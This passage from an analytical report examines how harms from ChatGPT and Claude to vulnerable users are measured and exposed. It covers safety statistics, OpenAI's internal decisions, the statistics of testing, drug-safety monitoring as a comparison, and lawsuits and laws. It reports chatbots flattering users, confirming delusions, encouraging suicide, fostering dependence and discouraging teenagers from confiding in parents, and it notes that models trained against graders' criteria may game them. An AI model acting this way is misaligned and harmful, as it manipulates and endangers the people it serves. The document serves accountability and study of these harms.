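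Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety team analysed the sample of conversations after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August. The estimates therefore describe users of the newer model, and nobody has published comparable estimates for the previous spring, when Adam Raine and Brooks were talking to GPT-4o. Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Among 800 million users, that would be 40 million to 120 million people. Most of them will never have a crisis, but they may be more vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with everything.

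### Improvements claimed for GPT-5

The same post describes an update to GPT-5 from 3 October 2025. OpenAI measured its effect in three ways.

| Area | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Fewer bad replies than August's GPT-5, in real use | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 39% | 65% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 65% | 77% to 91% |
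| Emotional reliance | 42% | about 80% | 50% to 97% |

More than 170 clinicians from a network that OpenAI had assembled helped with the work, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating replies. Pairs of raters agreed about whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so this is only fair agreement. It suggests there is often no single right answer for a company to train towards.

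The automated results are much more impressive than the clinicians' ratings, but there are reasons to trust them less. In the first row, the share of failing replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of nearly 90%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models did the grading and that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The August model was therefore bound to score poorly. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the new model and track its performance, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to match the graders' criteria.

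According to the addendum, the tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when the August version of GPT-5 came out, and OpenAI ran them on that version afterwards. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement in mental health emergencies, but the August version failed nearly three-quarters of the hard cases involving delusions, psychosis or mania. It may still have been an improvement, since GPT-4o may have done even worse.

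Outside experts broadly agreed that GPT-5 was safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a comparison by the child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab and had read Brooks's chats, praised the new model's advice as specific to each person's symptoms. But she said the model could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though the model still struggled when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

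OpenAI's later figures are harder to compare. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took old conversations with the previous model, removed the chatbot's last reply, had the new model write a replacement and labelled the result automatically. Using real conversations is sensible, but the old model wrote everything before the last reply, so the test cannot show where the new model would have led the user over several weeks. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw no improvement in the model's scores on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. In August 2026 OpenAI included tests with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies, and for the first time published separate tests for under-18s.

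The safety summaries of May 2026, which carry warning signs forward, are the feature that comes closest to tracking slow harm. OpenAI said this work covered self-harm and harm to others but did not mention delusions or dependence, so a user like Brooks might not have triggered a summary.

All these figures measure what the chatbot writes. Better replies are a good reason to expect less harm, but OpenAI has not published how many users got better or worse.

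### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a user comes away with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or having done something against their values.

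A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help. A larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers worked from these ratings and from summaries of groups of similar conversations, without reading the chats themselves. Because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards, they mainly measured the potential for harm.

| What the chatbot might distort | Severe cases | Example of a severe case |
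|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Confirming a user's belief in a government plot |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | A user who trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | A user who hands over decisions in many parts of life |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would fall in the first category. In one group of severe cases, Claude had treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that people were persecuting the user, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". ChatGPT told Stein-Erik Soelberg much the same about his mother's printer, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

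In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Cases of people acting against their own values were rarer, at 0.018%. Some of these people had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then told Claude they regretted it.

The study's most useful result for detecting slow harm comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but still above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. So ratings can alert a company to messages that users regret sending, but they will make conversations that led users into delusions look helpful.

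Ratings feed into training, so the researchers also tested a reward model. They had one Claude model generate 3,600 conversations designed to invite a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Another Claude model then wrote 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the reward model scored highest did not change the share of disempowering replies much. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but training on this reward model would apparently not have removed the problem.

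Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June. Anthropic had released new models in May, but the share climbed gradually over several months instead of jumping at the release. Different kinds of users may also have started leaving ratings, so there was no obvious update to withdraw.

The rates are rough. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" rating counts as within range when the human chose "severe". The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Anthropic's 0.076% for severely distorted beliefs isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania, because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of people.

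A more serious limit is that Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation on its own. Forty mildly flattering chats with one lonely person would look the same in their data as forty chats with forty people. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards also worked mainly on individual exchanges and could miss patterns that develop over time. It suggested studying users instead of single conversations, which would require closer monitoring of people's private lives.

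### What OpenAI knew, and when

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their November 2025 investigation. Concern about vulnerable users went back to 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Replika was then using OpenAI's language model, and some of its users said they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

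Employees argued over whether to allow this use. Some thought it was too risky, while others said adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

The investigation also describes in more detail how OpenAI chose the flattering update of April 2025. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test that followed, users preferred one candidate, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Before release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone did what the company calls a "vibe check". The team found that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily. Employees set up a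 chat channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI still released HH. Its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The people responsible for noticing this kind of fault did notice it, but they had only an impression to set against the numbers from the A/B test. One of those numbers was how often people return, which doesn't distinguish satisfied users from dependent ones.

By June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was telling colleagues about work to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Altman acknowledged on X that there could be serious problems "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states".

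Commercial pressure continued after the safer model came out. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. He wrote that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Wong told the reporters that the company wants ChatGPT to help people thrive, and that it tracks whether they return because this shows the product is useful. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the strange emails of March 2025 had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

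Kwon's and Krueger's statements can both be true. OpenAI knew from 2020 that lonely and suicidal people would confide in its models, but it may not have expected a chatbot to persuade a recruiter that he had broken the world's encryption. Former employees who gave warnings are also more likely to talk to a newspaper than those who saw no problem. Even so, the investigation is good evidence that someone could have looked for these harms earlier.

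### Why a short test finds nothing

How much could a better test before release have found? Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new version seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 each month, and that the company tries it on 10,000 users for a week. The expected number of cases is:

10,000 × 1/100,000 × 7/30 ≈ 0.02

The test has about a 98% chance of finding nothing. If the company then releases the version to 800 million people, the version will harm 8,000 of them a month.

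If none of the n people in a test is harmed, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases among n people is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a rate above 3/n would probably have produced at least one case.

For 10,000 users, 3/n is 3 in 10,000 a week, which would be 240,000 a week among 800 million people. A test that finds no cases is therefore compatible with a rate more than 100 times higher than the one in the example.

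OpenAI could fix this part of the problem with a bigger test. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 a month, it would need to test about 300,000 people for a month, or 1.3 million for a week. It has far more users than that.

But this assumes the harm never happens without the chatbot, and some people would have breakdowns anyway. Suppose 10 users in 100,000 would have a crisis each month regardless, and the new version raises that to 11. The company would need to follow two groups of about 16 million people each for a month to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be about 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so such a test is possible. But the company would also need a way to learn who had a crisis, and people who end up in hospital or die may just stop writing.

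Larger samples don't help if the harm takes longer to appear than the test lasts. If it never appears before three months of use, a week-long test on new users will find no cases, whether it includes 10,000 people or 100 million. The rule of three would still give a reassuringly low upper bound, but only for the rate of harm that appears in the first week.

Testing the new version on existing users doesn't solve this. Some of them will have used the chatbot for months, but in older versions, so any crises that result will appear equally in the groups using the old and new versions. The company would have to keep a random group on the old version for perhaps half a year. OpenAI was updating GPT-4o so often that the version under study would be long out of date by the end of such a test.

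Instead of running a long study, a company could look for early signs of harm, such as rising hours of use, chats through the night or fewer mentions of friends. This would be much faster, but someone would first have to show that those signs predict harm, which itself requires a long study.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Better detection helps only if someone acts on it. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people at her home and at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then apparently killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

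Victims and their families have sued OpenAI, alleging that an automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The suits also allege that a safety team reviewed the chats and recommended contacting the police, but that company leaders overruled it. British Columbia has sued too (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

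OpenAI said it did not report the account because it saw no evidence of an imminent attack, according to AFP's *OpenAI facing ‘waves’ of lawsuits over mass shooting* (2026). Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Kwon said it was "completely untrue" that the people who make these decisions do not prioritise safety. He also denied that Chris Lehane, the executive whom the plaintiffs blame for the decision not to report the account, was involved in it.

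This was violence against other people rather than slow harm to a user, but the timing creates a similar problem. A rule that covers only imminent danger will miss an attack that is eight months away unless somebody checks again. Closing the account made a second check less likely. Știrile ProTV's *ChatGPT, chemat în judecată de familiile victimelor atacului armat din Canada* reported that Van Rootselaar opened another account, which OpenAI says it didn't discover until after the shooting. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI tells banned users they can return with a different email address.

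The lawyers also claim that OpenAI stayed silent because reporting one case "would mean reporting thousands". If that was the reasoning, it had some basis. For example, if reviewers found 2,000 accounts a year that seemed to discuss an attack, and two of the users were going to carry one out, reporting every account would send the police to 1,998 people who were not going to attack anyone. But a company has other options, such as reviewing a worrying account again after a month and watching for the same person's return. OpenAI says it has since strengthened how it assesses and escalates threats, and improved its detection of people who repeatedly break its rules.

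Outsiders can't yet judge how clear the danger was. Infobae reported that OpenAI, in a request to dismiss 41 lawsuits, said none of more than 10,000 messages had mentioned the school. OpenAI also said that use of the account had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three, starting in November. The company wants the full history kept under seal. The province and the school district say that history contains more than 29,000 messages. The larger count may include ChatGPT's replies or a second account.

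Adam Raine's 377 flagged messages may be another case where a company detected a risk but didn't escalate it, if OpenAI's own systems recorded the flags at the time. In self-harm cases, OpenAI can now alert a user's Trusted Contact instead of the police, after automated systems and trained reviewers have both checked for signs of danger.

### How drug safety monitoring catches slow harms

Defenders of the routine-engineering claim have a good answer, which is that other industries had the same statistical problem and learned to deal with it. Medicine is the best comparison, because a drug can also hurt a few people slowly while helping most of those who take it.

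Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few thousand people before approval, so they know they will miss rare side effects. Monitoring therefore continues after the drug goes on sale. A doctor or patient who suspects a side effect files a report that gives the drug, the dates and what happened. The manufacturer must pass on any serious reports it receives. Regulators collect the reports in a shared database and look for combinations of drug and illness that turn up more often than expected.

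One common method compares proportions. Suppose 40 of 2,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, or 2%, while 5,000 of a million reports about other drugs mention it, or 0.5%. The ratio is 4, which is high enough to investigate. The regulator doesn't need to know how many people took the drug, and the method can work even if doctors report only a small fraction of cases, as long as they don't report some illnesses much more readily than others.

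A high ratio is only a reason to look more closely. The next step is to compare the medical records of people who took the drug with those of similar people who didn't, or to run a long trial. If the risk is real, the regulator can require a warning, restrict who gets the drug or take it off the market.

The painkiller Vioxx shows what long trials can detect. Merck began selling it in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a trial against a placebo found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. The company reported that the difference appeared after about 18 months of treatment, so a three-week trial could not have found it, however large. Heart attacks are also common, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect a painkiller, just as a doctor whose patient became depressed would have little reason to suspect a chatbot. The example is only partly reassuring,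 because Vioxx had been on sale for five years by the time it was withdrawn.

Chatbots lack much of this system. A doctor usually knows what drugs a patient is taking because another doctor prescribed them, but few doctors ask about chatbot use, and Sewell Setzer's therapist didn't know that he used Character.AI. A patient's side-effect report has a standard form and goes to people trained to read it, while Brooks's report of psychological harm went to ordinary customer support.

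A drug also stays the same for years, whereas GPT-4o changed several times in a few months under one name. Any report about a chatbot would therefore need to record the exact version, the stored memories and roughly how long the person had used it. The company holds all this information, so if the user agreed to share it, a useful report would be easier to produce than many medical ones.

Outside researchers can reanalyse drug reports and medical records, but they have little access to chats. Anthropic acknowledges that these researchers must rely on what AI companies choose to publish or on public collections of chats, which may not reflect normal use. In spring 2026 the company let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude conversations using its privacy tool. This is an improvement, but researchers would still need to link the chats to what happened to people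 afterwards.

Companies could probably build most of the missing parts. A company could add a button for reporting psychological harm, follow up with volunteers for a year, and share its counts with competitors and an outside body that publishes them. But the drug industry's record gives little reason to leave this to the companies. Britain set up its national scheme for reporting side effects in 1964, after thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

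## Lawsuits and laws as ways of finding the harm

Without a reporting scheme like the one for medicines, the public has learned about most of these cases because somebody sued or spoke to a reporter. A company's test shows how a chatbot answers messages the testers thought of, whereas lawyers in a lawsuit start with a person who came to harm and work backwards.

### What a lawsuit can bring out

A civil case in the United States usually has four stages.

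1. **Complaint.** The plaintiff sets out what happened and can quote any chats they have.
2. **Motion to dismiss.** The company argues that even if all of this is true, the law gives the plaintiff no claim.
3. **Discovery.** Each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.
4. **Trial or settlement.**

Most of what the public knows so far comes from the first stage. The Raines and Megan Garcia got into their sons' devices or accounts, and Allan Brooks exported his own chats. Their complaints describe the user's side in great detail but contain much less about what the company knew. Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave the fullest account of OpenAI's internal arguments, which they got by interviewing employees rather than through a court order.

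Discovery could help answer two questions about OpenAI that no test of ChatGPT could. One is whether the company's own systems flagged Adam Raine's messages at the time, or whether his family's lawyers scored them later. The other is whether public relations officials overrode the safety team. The Tumbler Ridge suits allege that they did, as OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported, but OpenAI disputes this.

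Courts can move quickly when someone is in danger. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a woman who feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs within eight days of her suing. By contrast, the estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother were still seeking his complete logs months after the two died.

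### Late cases and unusual ones

The first lawsuits in the Sewell Setzer, Adam, Soelberg and Mathias Habib cases came four to eight months after the deaths. Mathias's family said they spent three months without information while Lebanese police examined his devices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Such delays add to the months in which the harm developed.

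Lawsuits also give a poor idea of how common a harm is. Someone has to suspect the chatbot, get hold of the chats, find a lawyer and be willing to make private messages public. If half of the families who reached each of those four steps completed it, only one in 16 affected families would sue. Families are more likely to get that far when the transcript contains something shocking, so courts will see few people whose chatbot simply kept them company until they lost touch with their friends.

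Treating many lawsuits as proof of a high rate of harm would be just as wrong. Roughly 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so a group of 800 million would have about 72,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT affected nobody. Lawyers could probably find a few dozen appalling transcripts among that many deaths whether ChatGPT made suicide more common or less. Lawsuits also leave out people whom ChatGPT persuaded to get help, since they have no reason to sue.

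Some slow harms may not qualify as legal injuries. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a defence-side article, cites a federal case in New York in which gamblers blamed the design of the DraftKings betting app for their addiction. The judge dismissed those claims because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. A court that applied the same rule to chatbots might hear a case like Adam's but reject one from a man who lost five months and his savings to a delusion.

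The public may never see the documents a company hands over in a lawsuit. Judges often let the parties mark material as confidential, so the lawyers can use it in the case but cannot publish it. One decent reason for this is that chats can contain secrets about relatives and friends who never agreed to appear in a lawsuit. But confidentiality also keeps the evidence from researchers and engineers at other companies. Garcia's settlement removed the chance that a trial would make her son's last messages public.

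### The coordinated cases in California

California courts can put similar lawsuits from different counties under one judge, so that the parties argue shared questions and exchange shared documents once. On 14 November 2025, lawyers for seven plaintiffs, including Brooks, asked for one judge to handle those seven cases and the Raines'. Five of the eight cases concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Only two of the eight involved minors.

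OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank, the executor for Soelberg's mother, opposed it. The Raines had sued first and may not have wanted to wait for the others. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) and added four newer cases, creating the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. He paused all 12 cases until a permanent judge could take over. During the pause, nobody could file a motion to force disclosure, but the two sides still had to negotiate over documents already requested.

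Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. On 4 August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned the lawyers to work together without "undue disagreement or delay". The approval came 343 days after the Raines sued.

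The proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal, which described a central legal question as still open. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, said the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. So the court appears not to have ruled on the merits of their claims.

The plaintiffs mainly argue that ChatGPT had a defective design, that OpenAI failed to warn people about it, and that the company was careless in testing and releasing it. In their petition, they blame a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, constant availability and a tendency to keep conversations going. These features could all affect a person gradually, so the petition describes slow harm better than a complaint about one terrible reply would.

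Plaintiffs in four of the first eight cases also claim negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. The law they cite makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. They could have trouble showing that the act was deliberate, since a chatbot rather than an employee wrote the messages.

The petition claims more than the research supports in places. It states flatly that ChatGPT can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users, but the medical records better support the idea that chatbots worsen an existing illness. It also says the eight cases involve the same version of the product. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* identifies that product as GPT-4o, which OpenAI changed several times under one name. The lawyers will need to determine which version each person used and when.

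They expect to obtain terabytes of data. Complete records for 33 people, including the model version, stored memories and internal safety scores, would be better than the data Moore and colleagues had for their 19 users. An expert would still need to compare them with similar records from users who stayed well.

### The federal ruling in the Soelberg case

Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, while his mother's estate sued in state court, and her estate's case became part of JCCP 5431. In March 2026 OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case brought by Soelberg's estate. OpenAI relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court step aside in exceptional circumstances when a state court is handling substantially the same dispute.

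On 13 April, Seeborg refused to halt the federal case, which is about whether ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's suicide. The state case is about whether it contributed to Soelberg killing his mother. Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that deciding one case would settle the other, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He also wrote that OpenAI and the other defendants "repeatedly misstate the law".

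The ruling decided which court should hear the case, not whether ChatGPT contributed to either death. One of Seeborg's reasons was that a duty to warn depends on what the defendants knew, and they may have known different things about violence towards oneself and violence towards others, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported. That gives the estate's lawyers a good reason to ask when OpenAI first learned about each risk.

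### How the defences have fared

Character.AI's first defence was free speech. Judge Anne Conway was not ready to accept that a chatbot's output is speech, and in July 2025 she refused to let the question go to an appeals court early, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The case then settled, so no higher court ruled on the question.

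AI companies may also invoke Section 230 as a defense. This US law shields online services from civil claims over content that other people supply, and it has often protected social media companies from claims about their users' posts. It seems a poor fit for ChatGPT because the replies come from OpenAI's own model. Plaintiffs also try to avoid it by suing over design features rather than content.

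OpenAI's main argument in California is that ChatGPT is "a software-based service", not a product. This matters because the maker of a defective product can be strictly liable, meaning liable even if it was careful. Courts have disagreed about similar technology. In 2023 a California judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state decided to examine social media platforms one feature at a time. Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed because they concerned specific features of the app.

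Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

If OpenAI wins this argument, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still sue for negligence. They would then have to prove that the company was careless, which would make its emails and test results even more important as evidence. The public might therefore eventually learn just as much even if the families lose on this point.

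Plaintiffs who claim a design defect often have to show that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review notes that this may be difficult with a language model, because nobody can trace a particular reply to a line of code. Plaintiffs might instead compare models. In the tests by Moore, Mock and colleagues, the older GPT-4 Turbo showed less delusional behaviour than GPT-4o, so OpenAI had already built a model that did better on this measure. The company could reply that GPT-4 Turbo was worse in other ways.

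Disputing causation is probably the strongest defence, and no court has yet tested it properly in the cases described here. In California, the plaintiffs have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in causing an injury, though it need not be the only cause or even the main one. That helps families whose relatives were already ill, since a chatbot that made an illness much worse could qualify. But a jury would still have to decide how the person would have fared without it.

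OpenAI has also argued that it isn't responsible for what users do against its rules or without its knowledge. It told a court that Adam had misused ChatGPT. In suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it said that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). OpenAI was still asking for dismissal in late November, after the plaintiffs had amended their claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

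That argument is stronger for a stranger's crime than for a user's gradual decline. A gunman can hide his plans from a chatbot, but Adam told ChatGPT about his attempts. Conway had already treated the risk in Garcia's case as foreseeable.

### Nine states against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued Altman, and its attorney general opened a criminal investigation into the company, according to Rinkerman (2026), a lawyer who reviewed the Florida cases. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed their own suit. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these eight states used the same outside lawyers and that long passages of their suits are identical.

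The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, saying it presented ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy when it was harming people, especially children. Their examples of harm include encouraging suicide and delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, much as the Raines allege it did with Adam.

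A deception claim largely avoids the problem of causation. Under consumer protection law, a state generally has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, not that its product caused a particular death. The states can compare OpenAI's public assurances with what its staff knew when the company made them. That comparison could reveal internal warnings about slow harm even if nobody can prove what ChatGPT did to any one user.

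Consumer protection laws generally let a court fine a company and order it to change its practices. In August 2026, for example, Meta agreed to pay nearly every state a total of $18 billion and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The settlement also ended a trial, so the states gave up whatever further testimony would have revealed.

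OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

That average is compatible with a serious problem. If one teenager in 100 used ChatGPT for four hours a day and the others averaged 12 minutes, the overall average would be just over 14 minutes. Adam started by using it for homework and ended up using it for close to four hours a day.

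### Laws that could reveal harm sooner

A lawsuit normally begins after the damage is done. Regulators could learn of a problem earlier if companies had to report warning signs routinely. Three American measures come closest to requiring such reports.

| Measure | What companies must report | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and safety procedures | Office of Suicide Prevention | 1 July 2027, then yearly |
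| New York's AI companion law | No routine reports | | Safety duties began on 5 November 2025 |
| Federal Trade Commission orders | Answers to a set of questions | The commission | Orders sent in September 2025 |

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and to limit the sexual material that minors see, Bloomberg Government reported. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. That probably includes ChatGPT, although OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is mainly a productivity tool. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

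The reporting duty is narrower. As signed, the law requires each company to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, and how it detects and responds to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify any user, and the office will publish the data.

A yearly total of referrals would not have revealed Adam's situation. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At one referral per user per week, the total would be about 62 million a year. Even if all of the 100 or so warnings that OpenAI counted for Adam qualified as referrals, they would be about one in 600,000. The total would also rise if more users were in trouble or if the company got better at noticing them.

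A report that counts hotline referrals would have missed Brooks until too late, since ChatGPT suggested a hotline only after his delusion had collapsed. A more useful report would count the people who repeatedly triggered warnings over several months, and how many of them had been using the chatbot more each week. Companies could supply those numbers without naming anyone.

New York's law requires companion chatbots to have a way of detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. If Setzer had lived in New York after the law took effect, he might have received more consistent warnings. But Roose reported that Setzer already knew Daenerys wasn't real, and nothing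 in the law would have let a regulator or his parents see how attached he had become.

The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to provide information for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. It asked how they test for harm before release, monitor it afterwards and make money from users' engagement.

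Complete answers to those questions in 2024 might have exposed the gap between OpenAI's safety classifiers and the rest of its safety work. But the inquiry concerns children and teenagers, and six of the first eight California cases involve adults. The orders also produce only one set of answers, which go to the commission, not the public. In a similar study of social media, the commission sent its orders in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT and retired it in less than half that time.
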